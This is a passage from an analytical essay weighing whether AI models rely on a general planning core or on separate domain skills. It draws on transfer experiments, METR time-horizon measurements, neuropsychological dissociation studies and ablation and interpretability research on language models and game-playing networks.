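Laundry and dishes were much harder. No model succeeded at the laundry, and only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes. Clumsy hands could explain these failures only if clothes and dishes are harder to handle than the part Astra fitted onto the cart in all ten episodes. Perhaps clothes are harder because they are soft and dishes because they are thin. Evaluators could check this with a stiff, box-shaped bundle of laundry.

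Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to be the main problem with dishes. Laurente-Ticong reports an additional experiment in which the models were told that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine still broke it at least once. The cause was probably their perception, their control of the hands, or a failure to take what they were told into account.

Robocurve's experiment is closer to a real bottleneck test. New control software raised Astra's success with the three bottles from 5 in 10 attempts to all 10. If the software had made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about 3% of the time. The median time also fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. Both set-ups allowed the same number of calls to the model. The new software removed a limit on how Astra could act, without deciding what Astra should do. These results are good evidence that Astra already had the skill to plan that task.

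A similar experiment could show whether Astra can already plan the laundry. Evaluators could give it a reliable command for picking up a garment, a written list of where each garment is, or both. They could also give it a perfect step-by-step plan but no help with seeing or grasping. This wouldn't test Astra's planning, but if it still couldn't load any laundry, something other than planning would be enough to explain its failure.

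## Testing whether training coverage explains the gaps

Astra might still fail at laundry even with reliable hands and a list of where every garment is. The next likely cause would be its training, since developers give models a huge amount of practice at programming and mathematics and very little at chores. Too little training can cause a gap in three ways, but only one is evidence against a general steering core.

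Suppose a model is excellent at software but bad at organising house moves, which its training hardly covered. It may just be missing knowledge, with a planner that would work if it knew, for example, that removal firms fill up at the end of the month. It may instead have a disengaged core, meaning that it has the facts and a planner that could use them, but writes a generic checklist because training never rewarded planning in response to requests like this. Or it may have separate skills, and training built one for software but not for house moves.

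The low score fits all three explanations, but each predicts a different result from attempts to fix it. If knowledge is missing, a sheet of facts about removals should help a lot. If the core exists but isn't being used, a little practice, or perhaps just an instruction to plan, should be enough, because the ability to plan is already there. If the skill never developed, neither remedy should help much.

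### How transfer separates the explanations

Transfer, in which training in one domain improves performance in another, is a better test than scores alone because it involves changing the model. Suppose success in a domain is the core multiplied by knowledge of that domain. The core is 0.6, and knowledge is 0.95 for software and 0.5 for house moves. The developer then trains the model only on software until the core reaches 0.9. A rival model starts with the same scores but has two separate skills.

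| | Software | House moves |
|---|---|---|
| Both models before training | 57% | 30% |
| Model with a core, after training | 85.5% | 45% |
| Model with separate skills, after training | 85.5% | 30% |

The size of the improvement is also informative, because a stronger core should raise both scores by the same proportion, here by half.

The test is harder to interpret if the model has a core but doesn't use it for some tasks. Software training would strengthen the planner, but the house-move score would stay at 30% because the model still wouldn't use the planner there. A lack of transfer therefore doesn't rule out a core. A better experiment would give the same house-move practice to two copies of the model, only one of which has had extra software training. If that copy learns more from the practice, the software training must have improved something the model can use for house moves.

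Positive transfer can also mislead. The training data may overlap, for example if the software exercises include a program for scheduling deliveries. Training on any hard problems may also teach a general habit, such as checking one's work, which helps on almost every task. (Someone who counts checking as part of steering could call this a shared component, but it is much less than a shared planner.) Answer formatting is often the most important explanation. A model that puts its answer in a place the marking program doesn't check will score close to zero, and training on any task with a fixed answer format may correct this.

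### Training on mathematics alone

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 openly available models tuned for reasoning. Most of the models that were good at mathematics had not improved much in other areas. The training method was the best predictor of whether gains in mathematics transferred to those areas. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, led to more transfer than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked solutions.

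These models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics problems only. One copy learned by reinforcement. The other two imitated a larger model's solutions, either with its long reasoning or without it. The percentages correct were:

| Test | Before | Reinforcement | Imitation, long reasoning | Imitation, no long reasoning |
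|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (four tests) | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 | 32.3 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.3 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 48.7 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |

Training on mathematics raised the planning scores sixfold, but this is weak evidence for a steering core. The trained copy of the model that improved least at mathematics improved most at planning, so better mathematical reasoning is unlikely to be the cause. Probably the original model seldom gave its answers in a form that the grading program could read, and all three kinds of training fixed that.

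This one test also distorts the study's summary measure, the transferability index:

index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests / average relative gain on mathematics)

The planning test score rose from 10.7 to 65.4, a relative gain of 511%, which is far larger than the gains on the other tests. Without the planning test, the published index on other reasoning tests would fall from 79.6 to about 15 for the copy trained by reinforcement, and from 68.6 to about zero for the copy that imitated long reasoning.

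The programming result is more convincing. Reinforcement on mathematics raised the programming score by 11 points, although the training included no programming. A shared core would explain this, but so would a habit of catching mistakes. Huan and colleagues compared the trained copies' word choices with the original model's and found that reinforcement mainly changed the use of logical words such as "But" and "So", while imitation changed many words unrelated to the task. A model that writes "But" more often may simply be catching more of its own mistakes.

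The imitation copies show why failed transfer should be interpreted cautiously. They got worse at programming and lost 27 points or more at following instructions, even though they started as the same network as the copy that improved. Their failure to transfer reflects how they were trained more than how many planners the original model had.

### Reinforcement learning across six domains

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, collected a set of training problems called Guru, which covers mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, simulation (such as predicting what a program will output) and questions about tables. They took 3,000 problems from each domain, trained a separate copy of a model on each set, and tested every copy on all six domains. The pattern of results was very similar for the two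 sizes of Qwen2.5 they used.

Mathematics, programming and science improved after training in other domains, but logic, simulation and tables improved little unless the model trained on them directly. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is because pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text, had already covered a great deal of mathematics, code and science. On this view, reinforcement learning brings out skills that pretraining has already built, but has to build the others itself.

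They looked for such latent skills by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem in a fraction p of its attempts, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. On AIME, a school mathematics competition, the smaller Guru model did better than the model it was trained from when both had a few attempts, but the original caught up at 64. Training had therefore mostly made an existing skill more reliable, as we would expect if the skill had been disengaged. On zebra puzzles, where clues such as "the Norwegian lives next to the blue house" determine who lives where, the Guru models stayed ahead however many attempts the originals had, which looks more like a new skill. The distinction isn't clean, though, because the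 larger Guru model also stayed ahead on AIME.

The zebra puzzles also produced a large gap between two models of the same size, the larger Guru model and Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was trained mostly on mathematics. Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 47.5% on AIME to the Guru model's 34.9%, but only 0.5% on the puzzles to the Guru model's 45.2%. This is weak evidence that mathematics and logic puzzles need separate skills, because Open-Reasoner-Zero probably wasn't producing answers that the marking program could read. The puzzles give partial credit, so even random answers should score far more than 0.5%.

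Cheng and colleagues took more care over this in their main experiment. They trained each copy until it stopped improving, so that it had time to learn the answer format, and they gave every copy the same general instructions. They also removed any problem whose text appeared in full inside another. That eliminated 27.2% of the mathematics problems, but it wouldn't remove a mathematics problem that depends on the same trick as a programming problem.

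Training on harder problems didn't always transfer better. Training the smaller model on mostly difficult mathematics instead of a mixture raised its AIME score from 15.8% to 21.7%, but lowered its score on HumanEval, a fairly easy programming test, from 82.3% to 73.1%. If harder mathematics had strengthened a planner that programming also uses, we would expect the programming score to rise too. However, that score collapsed suddenly partway through training, so the model may have lost some basic habit rather than become worse at planning programs.

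### Agents trained in one environment

Most of those tests ask for a single answer, which involves much less steering than acting, seeing what happens and trying again. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, studied transfer between four environments in which a model has to do all of this. They are a household with chores, an online shop, a science laboratory and the box-pushing game Sokoban, all presented as text. Four copies of one small model each trained in one environment by reinforcement learning. Their success rates, in percent, were:

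| Trained on | Household | Shop | Sokoban | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them (starting model) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| Household | 82.5 | Lower | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Shop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| Laboratory | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

(The study gives two different figures for the household copy in the shop, both lower than the starting model's.)

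Every copy got much better in its own environment and worse in all the others. The household and laboratory tasks both involve finding and handling objects in a series of steps, so if household practice had improved a general planner, the laboratory score should have gone up. It fell by almost half. This is the best evidence in any of these studies for separate skills, at least in a small model.

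Yet if the skills were completely separate, household training would have left performance in the other environments unchanged, and instead it declined. Taking up squash can make someone's tennis worse because both use the same arm. Similarly, household training must have altered something that the laboratory tasks also use. This could be a planner, but it could also be how the model reads a description or words its commands.

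Another experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that reading is part of the answer. They added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to half of the practice runs and left the tasks unchanged. The copy trained in the shop then scored 25.8% in the household, up from 21.9% before any training, whereas without the added details its score fell to 17.0%. Ordinary training may have taught the model to rely on the exact layout of the shop's pages, which hid any benefit to its planning. The added details had a much weaker effect on the copy trained on Sokoban, which still did worse than the starting model in the other environments.

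Earlier exposure also mattered. The original model almost never succeeded in the laboratory, even after extensive reinforcement learning, presumably because it had so few successes to learn from. Liu and colleagues therefore added a warm-up in which the model imitated expert demonstrations of laboratory tasks, along with its own attempts at chores and shopping. Later training on Sokoban cut success in the shop by 56% without the warm-up, but by only 11% with it. Sokoban, which wasn't in the warm-up, became more vulnerable. Training in the shop cut Sokoban success by 36% after the warm-up, but had almost no effect without it.

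The model's own attempts at chores and shopping included failures, so familiarity with an environment alone seems to have protected performance there. This supports the idea that some gaps come from missing local knowledge. But Liu and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B, a very small model by current standards, and trained each copy in only one environment. Leading developers train much larger models in many environments at once, and a general planner may need those conditions to develop.

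### Task length across domains

Most comparisons of frontier models across domains have to rely on scores, because outsiders can't retrain the models. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, makes the scores easier to compare by converting them into time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon h is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the model completes half the time. For a task that takes people a time t, METR's statistical model is

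ln(odds of success) = β × log₂(h / t)

The slope β is about 0.6 on METR's own tasks. A model with a one-hour horizon should therefore succeed at about 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared nine benchmarks. The best models of early 2025 had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, competition mathematics and science questions, but horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that required operating a computer through its screen. The gap in physical work was just as large, since METR (2026) put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes.

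Training coverage is only one possible cause. On one computer-use benchmark, inaccurate mouse clicks were involved in 75% of the failures its creators examined, which suggests a bottleneck in perception or control. But models also had short horizons on another benchmark that described web pages in text, so clicking can't be the whole explanation. Computer-use horizons were growing about as fast as software horizons but were about two years behind. A shared ability held back by a bottleneck could produce this pattern, and so could separate skills that developers started working on at different times.

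A hundredfold gap in task length also need not mean a huge gap in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement in ability than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If computer use follows a similar curve, a small improvement in ability could greatly lengthen the time horizon for computer-use tasks.

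By 2026, the software tasks had become too short to measure the best models reliably. In May, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, it published new results in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. The models kept improving quickly at tasks with checkable answers. But when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

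### Whether competence belongs to particular tasks

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk, offered an extreme version of the separate-skills view in *A Bear Case* (2025). He argued that language models are good at particular tasks whose solutions appeared in their training data, and at very similar ones, rather than at whole domains. On his view, a model can do one task and fail at another that anyone who could do the first would find easy. He expected reinforcement learning to make models reliable in fixed environments, but he thought they would fail elsewhere and that the training would not generalise much beyond domains where answers are easy to check.

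Ruthenis thinks general agency is possible but expects it to come from a different approach to AI. He sees it as the ability to keep pursuing a goal when a problem has grown far more complicated than any memorised template. He argued that if language models had even a slight degree of this ability, the simple agent software of 2023 would have brought it out, and nobody would have needed increasingly elaborate software. This argument is unconvincing because simple software can fail to bring out a skill that a model has, as happened with GPT-6 Astra when it played the ARC-AGI-3 games in the standard set-up.

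One commenter on the post replied that training in sufficiently varied environments should produce general agency. Yudkowsky's argument about overlapping patterns gives a reason to expect this. A model trained in two environments can learn a separate set of tricks for each, but with ten thousand it may be easier to learn one procedure that works in all of them. The main unknown is how varied the environments have to be before the general procedure becomes easier to learn than the tricks.

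The Guru models provide a modest test of the reply. Cheng and colleagues trained them on six domains, then used two tests from outside those domains to compare them with models that other researchers had trained on a narrower range of problems. The larger Guru model scored 34.3% on LiveBench, a mixed set of questions, compared with 28.8% for the best of the other models, but it only matched the best of them on following instructions. The smaller Guru model scored slightly below the best of the other models on both tests. However, six domains of reasoning problems provide very little variety, and hardly any of those problems required the model to act as an agent.

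Ruthenis expected reports of AI innovations to turn out to be misleading, but Astra's spanning-tree algorithm is a clear counterexample. The algorithm couldn't have been in the training data, because no one had found it. Ruthenis also wrote that if AI solved mathematics, his other predictions might be invalid, but plenty of mathematics is still unsolved. The algorithm shows that models can go far beyond their examples in domains where answers are relatively easy to check, which is compatible with his claim that the skill won't spread to other domains.

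This claim has held up better. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. The industry has trained models heavily on tasks that a computer can mark, which is in effect a large test of transfer. If this training had strengthened a core that research judgement also depends on, we might expect open-ended work to have improved more.

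But all three explanations of thin coverage predict a gap like this. Models may lack knowledge of what makes a research question worthwhile, much of which experts never write down. They may have the judgement but seldom use it, because training rewarded them for finishing tasks rather than for asking whether the tasks were worth doing. Or they may lack the judgement altogether. Acceptance by reviewers is also a crude measure, because a model's papers could improve a lot and still be rejected. Comparing scores on a continuous scale before and after more training on verifiable tasks would give better evidence.

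There are also large gaps within a single field. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. The last figure is surprising because OpenAI's models are excellent at programming, so lack of coding practice can't explain it. The code may depend on details of OpenAI's own systems that the agents don't know, or the tasks may be harder. Ruthenis could cite these figures as evidence that competence is task-specific, but would first have to adjust them for difficulty.

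Ilya Sutskever's remark that models generalise much worse than people suggests a more moderate position. In the same 2025 interview, he compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours, also does very well, and is likely to have the better career. He thought models were like the first student, only more so. If he is right, we should expect weak transfer from any particular kind of training. But his comparison concerns how much a learner gets out of practice, not how many mechanisms it has. The first student presumably uses the same brain areas to plan programs and a career, and is just worse at planning a career.

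### Whether the logic of dissociation suits trained systems

Explaining gaps by training raises a problem for methods borrowed from neuropsychology. Inferences from patients like HM and KF assume that the patients had the same kind of mind before their injuries. AI models with different strengths did not start out normal and then lose an ability. A model that is bad at poetry because its developer trained it on code may have developed differently throughout, including in the parts it uses for code.

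The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith raised a similar objection about developmental disorders in the 1990s. Adults with Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition, usually have much better language than spatial skills. Some researchers took this as evidence of an intact language module and a damaged spatial one. Karmiloff-Smith replied that the genetic difference is present from the start and affects how the whole brain develops, so even a normal score may come from an abnormal process.

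The profile can also change with age. Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues compared people with Williams syndrome and people with Down's syndrome. The adults with Williams syndrome had larger vocabularies than those with Down's syndrome but were worse with numbers. Among toddlers, the two groups were equally delayed in vocabulary, and those with Williams syndrome were better at telling small numbers apart. A researcher inferring intact and missing modules from the toddlers would therefore reach very different conclusions from one studying the adults.

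This objection applies strongly to models from different companies. The second dimension, which Epoch AI called Claudiness, may for example reflect many years of different choices about data and design. Two models from different companies can show a perfect crossover even if their profiles did not come from a common system.

It applies less to checkpoints of one model, which are copies saved at different stages of training or after different further training. Liu and colleagues' four copies began as the same network, and the researchers know exactly what happened to each one afterwards. Neuropsychologists never have such a good common baseline. HM and KF never had identical brains, and nobody tested them on the same tasks before they were injured.

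Even with a common baseline, crossovers aren't easy to interpret. The household copy scored 82.5% on chores and 9.8% on Sokoban, while the Sokoban copy scored 20.0% and 49.8%. This very strong double dissociation shows only that each copy got better at what it practised. The usual inference also assumes that an injury only removes skills, whereas further training adds them. Changes on tasks a copy didn't practise are more informative, because the experiment's design doesn't guarantee them.

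Training methods also differ in how far they move a checkpoint from its baseline. Huan and colleagues measured how much training shifted the average pattern of activity inside their model. On mathematics problems, the shift was 8.5 after reinforcement learning and 19.2 to 21.4 after imitation, on the same arbitrary scale. Checkpoints trained by reinforcement learning are therefore probably safer to compare with one another, since each seems to retain more of the original model's workings.

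## Evidence from damaged brains and ablated models

Further training changes many parts of a model at once, which makes transfer hard to interpret. Damage can be much more selective, and it can reveal differences between systems with identical scores. If a model uses one planner for both software and house moves, disabling it should make the model worse at both, whereas if it uses a separate planner for each, disabling one planner should affect only its own task. Researchers damage neural networks by ablation, which means switching off chosen parts or replacing their activity with activity from another input.

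For example, a model succeeds at 80% of software tasks and 20% of house moves, and correctly answers 95% of questions that check whether it understood its instructions. Researchers then ablate parts that matter for software until the software score halves:

| What the ablation damaged | Software | House moves | Understanding instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 20% | 95% |
| A planner that both tasks share | 40% | 10% | 95% |
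| A planner for software only | 40% | 20% | 95% |
| The ability to understand instructions | 40% | 10% | 48% |

Without the last column, damage to a shared planner would look the same as damage to comprehension. The starting score in the weak domain must also be high enough for a drop to be detectable. A model that already fails every attempt to load laundry into the machine can't get worse at it, and with 100 attempts before and after, a drop from 20% to 10% would occur by chance about 5% of the time.

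### Where the damage lies

Neuropsychologists can't choose which part of a patient's brain to damage, but scans can show them where an injury is. In Davies's example of a brain with only two sides, a double dissociation favours two systems over one by 25.5 to 1 when nobody knows which side each patient has injured. If scans show that the injuries are on different sides, the ratio rises to 50.5 to 1, because two systems on opposite sides could never produce a double dissociation from injuries on the same side, and the scans rule out such injuries.

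This assumes that each system is in the same place in both patients. If the sides have a 50% chance of being swapped, the ratio falls back to 25.5. The assumption is reasonable for people but not for AI models from different training runs, which may use different neurons for the same job. Researchers can avoid the problem by ablating one part of a network, restoring it, and ablating another part of the same network.

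The location of the damage also matters when two abilities fail together. Patients who lose the meanings of words often start to misread irregular words such as "pint", and some researchers conclude that reading these words aloud depends on knowing what they mean. As Davies recounts, Coltheart and colleagues reply that the same disease happens to damage two separate abilities for anatomical reasons. They point to many patients who have lost word meanings but still read irregular words normally. Joint damage is good evidence for a shared component only if researchers have looked for such exceptions and found none.

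### The multiple-demand network

The best candidate for a steering core in the human brain is probably the multiple-demand network, a set of frontal and parietal regions that the neuroscientist John Duncan identified. *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* lists tasks that activate it, including holding information in mind, suppressing a response and switching attention. Its activity increases as tasks get harder, whether they involve words, space or arithmetic.

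Duncan's explanation is that any complex activity requires people to select and assemble the right mental operations for each stage. This is quite close to steering. It also fits the finding that people with low fluid intelligence make more errors as the number of rules in a task grows. Extra rules can cause errors even when people know that those rules don't currently apply. They seem to have trouble focusing on the relevant part of the task.

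Brain scans can show that the multiple-demand network is active, but not that people need it, so Alexandra Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues studied people with brain injuries. In 2010 they reported that patients who had lost more of the network tended to have lost more fluid intelligence, while the amount of damage elsewhere did not predict the loss. The editorial *Intra- and Inter-individual Variability of Executive Functions* cites the 2010 study in linking fluid intelligence to executive functions, the processes that control attention and behaviour. In 2018 Woolgar and colleagues found no such link for damage to language areas. *Integrated brain connectivity analysis with fMRI, DTI, and sMRI* also interprets the lesion evidence as tying fluid intelligence to the multiple-demand network rather than to language.

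Cases of aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, support this conclusion. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, cite patients whose arithmetic and general reasoning remained largely intact after damage confined to the language areas. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) cites newer evidence from aphasia that logical reasoning doesn't depend on language.

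The exact location is less certain. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* calls nearly all earlier lesion studies small, methodologically limited and inconclusive. It compared how 227 patients with damage on one side of the brain and 165 healthy people did on a difficult set of Raven's matrices. Only patients with frontal damage did worse, especially those with damage on the right. This supports the frontal part of Duncan's network but not the parietal part, although the patients without frontal damage may have had too few injuries in the relevant parietal regions to reveal an effect.

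These studies are good evidence that many kinds of problem need the same machinery, but they don't establish that this machinery does the steering. Losing the ability to concentrate would also make someone worse at nearly everything, and concentration might be an auxiliary factor rather than part of the core. Raven's matrices also specify the goal and present everything relevant on one page, whereas steering in ordinary life often involves deciding what to do next when nobody has set the problem.

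### Good test scores and failed errands

In 1991 Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess described three patients with frontal damage from head injuries who did well on intelligence tests but could not organise their daily lives. Shallice and Burgess sent them to a shopping street with a list of simple errands, such as buying bread, finding out an exchange rate and being at a particular place at a set time. The patients also had to follow rules, such as not entering a shop without buying something. They could do the individual errands, but they worked inefficiently, broke rules and left errands unfinished much more often than healthy people did.

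A single dissociation like this may just mean that errands are harder than intelligence tests. *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* (Smith, Pinasco and colleagues, 2022) describes evidence against that explanation. In earlier studies, loss of fluid intelligence predicted how badly patients did on several standard tests of executive function, but not on a more naturalistic task. If everyday tasks needed more of the same resource, losing it should have affected them at least as much. The evidence isn't conclusive, because everyday performance is hard to score reliably, and unreliable scores weaken correlations.

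The multiple-demand network therefore seems insufficient for steering through an ordinary day. Shallice and Burgess thought their patients had trouble setting reminders for themselves and acting on them at the right moment. Deciding whether that ability is part of a steering core or only supports one raises the same problem of definition as metacognition did. The patients' difficulties suggest that an AI model could succeed at well-defined problems, and even have something very like the multiple-demand network, yet still fail at a long, loosely structured project.

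### Whether executive functions are one ability

Psychologists have also studied the unity of executive functions in healthy people. In 2000 Akira Miyake and colleagues gave 137 students nine tasks to measure three functions: shifting between tasks, updating the contents of working memory, and inhibiting habitual responses. After they corrected for what was peculiar to each task, the three functions correlated at 0.42 to 0.63, so any two shared about 18% to 40% of their variance. Three related functions explained the results better than a single one, and they concluded that executive functions show both unity and diversity.

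Among the more complex tests, performance on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle often used to measure planning, depended mainly on inhibition. This makes sense because the solver often has to make a move that seems to lead away from the goal. So a low score on a planning test may come from a failure to resist the obvious move.

In later work, Miyake and Naomi Friedman found a common factor that accounted for all the shared variation in inhibition, alongside separate factors for updating and shifting. This pattern seems to fit a core with additional specialised abilities, but the evidence is still correlations between people, which Thomson's overlapping elements could also produce.

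### Ablating language models

AlKhamissi and colleagues used a method from brain research to look for specialised parts in language models. They showed models 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, then selected the units (individual numbers in a layer's output) whose response to sentences most exceeded their response to non-words. A model with 32 layers of 4,096 units has 131,072 units in total, so the top 1% is about 1,300.

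Disabling that 1% severely impaired the models' language. When asked to continue "The quick brown fox", the undamaged models wrote "jumps over the lazy dog", and so did most of the sampled models after losing the same number of random units. Mistral-7B wrote "fool" repeatedly after losing its language units. Scores on tests of grammar and comprehension fell sharply even when only 0.125% of the units were disabled, while disabling random units made little difference.

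This experiment also shows how joint damage can mislead. A model without its language units can't understand any question, so it fails at arithmetic, social reasoning and every other task presented in words. These broad failures don't show that the units are a general core, because people with aphasia can often still reason when a task doesn't depend on words.

AlKhamissi and colleagues then searched for a multiple-demand network by comparing activity during hard and easy arithmetic. If they had found one, disabling it should have hurt performance more on harder mathematics problems. This happened clearly in only three of the ten models. All ten were small, with at most 13 billion parameters.

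A larger follow-up makes even those three results doubtful. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models with up to 90 billion parameters. Disabling the units selected for mathematics harmed performance on stories about people's beliefs more than disabling the units selected for those stories. A shared core could explain this, but the method probably wasn't finding the units that mattered, because disabling the *least* active units harmed mathematics more than disabling the most active ones. The same caution applies to *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026), which found 586 units that responded more strongly to demanding mathematics but, according to a later study, did not test whether the model needed them.

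That later study provides the strongest evidence so far for separate machinery. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, examined six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. They wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and gave each neuron a score:

score = (activity on one problem − activity on the other) × sensitivity of the answer to that neuron

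They then replaced the activity of the top 0.1% of neurons for each task with activity from the alternative problem, and measured the effect on every other task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain, but by only 2.5% on tasks in different domains.

| Neurons disrupted | Drop on other tasks in the same domain | Drop in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
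| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Similar vocabulary within each domain doesn't seem to explain the pattern. GPT-2, an old model that represents the meanings of the words but can't do the reasoning tasks, showed only a broad division between language and everything else. Formal reasoning included arithmetic, logic and computer code, so the models shared machinery across tasks that look quite different. People use the multiple-demand network for these tasks. But disrupting its counterpart in the models barely affected social or physical reasoning, which is evidence against a general reasoning component.

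Han and colleagues' study is weaker evidence against a steering core. The tasks asked what a program would output, whether an object would float or how someone would feel, and none required the model to pursue a goal through several actions. The scoring formula could also miss a general control mechanism. A neuron that does the same thing for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16 gets a score of zero, even if the model couldn't solve either problem without it. A planner's activity would presumably vary with the problem, so the method should detect some of it. But Han and colleagues examined only the neurons in each layer's feed-forward network, not the attention heads that move information between words.

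Ablation can reveal shared parts when the tasks are more closely related. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) disabled units involved in reasoning about other people's beliefs in 20 language models and compared the effect with that of disabling the least active units. The results suggest that the models use some of the same units to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. The two tasks are too similar for this result to show a general core, but the same design would work for proofs and chores.

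### Plans inside game-playing networks

Researchers have to find a planner before they can test whether it is shared, and they have done this most convincingly in games. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that normally combines a neural network with a separate search through possible moves. They removed the search and asked whether the network looked ahead by itself.

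The researchers chose about 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. In each puzzle they slightly changed the position, then copied the network's activity for one square from the changed position into its processing of the original. Replacing the activity for the square Leela would move to after the opponent's reply had an unusually large effect, equivalent on average to reducing the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any ordinary square was equivalent to a fall to about 37%. A simple probe also identified that future move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a version of the network with random weights.

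The network therefore uses information about a future move to choose the present one. Jenner and colleagues did not show that it compares several lines of play, but Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it does, and that it can process positions up to seven moves ahead. Looking inside the network can also reveal hidden skills. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) attributes Leela's failures on some puzzles to learned preferences that override its look-ahead, whereas an evaluator judging only by its moves would have thought it hadn't looked ahead.

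In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) replaced one plan with another in an agent that had learned Sokoban by trial and error, pushing four boxes onto four targets. For each square of the board, a probe could read whether the agent's plan included stepping there or pushing a box off it, and in which direction. Together these readings formed a route, which often grew from the boxes and the targets at the same time. The plans became more accurate when the agent had to stand still for five steps before acting.

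To test whether the agent followed these plans, Bush and colleagues edited its internal activity to represent a longer route instead of the best one. With edits at the last layer, the agent took the longer walking route 98.8% of the time and pushed a box the longer way 80.6% of the time. Edits of similar size based on random probes succeeded 27.8% and 4.1% of the time, respectively. Damage alone could hardly produce this result, because a damaged agent would usually get stuck or wander rather than solve the puzzle by the route the researchers chose.

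Both networks steer, but each learned only one game, so neither can show whether a planner would work across different domains. Bush and colleagues also found planning in an agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man, but that agent was a different network.

### Planning circuits in language models

Language models are more relevant because one network handles many domains. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for plans that models make without writing them down. They counted a model's internal representation of a future word as a plan only if it helped cause the model to produce that word and also shaped the words leading up to it.

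In one test, Qwen-3 models had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose "an" instead of "a", a model must already represent the word "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the model with 14 billion parameters usually chose correctly. Hanna and Ameisen found internal features that represented "accountant" before the model wrote the article. Switching these features off made the model worse at choosing "an", and amplifying them fivefold where a model had failed made it much better.

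Rhyming couplets require a longer plan. An earlier study at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, given a first line ending in "grab it", planned the word "rabbit" in advance and wrote the next line to lead up to it. The Qwen models mostly didn't do this. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the features for the rhyme, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the rest of the line led up to it no better than before. The models used different mechanisms for articles and couplets, and Hanna and Ameisen describe the models' planning abilities as piecemeal, without a unified mechanism.

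This is direct evidence for separate planning skills, but only in fairly small models doing very small tasks. Hanna and Ameisen also suggest why the result might change. When a model learns to predict existing text, the text always supplies the correct next word, so the model never has to continue from its own bad choices. In reinforcement learning it does, which may create more pressure to plan. The frontier models of 2026 are much larger and have had a great deal of such training.

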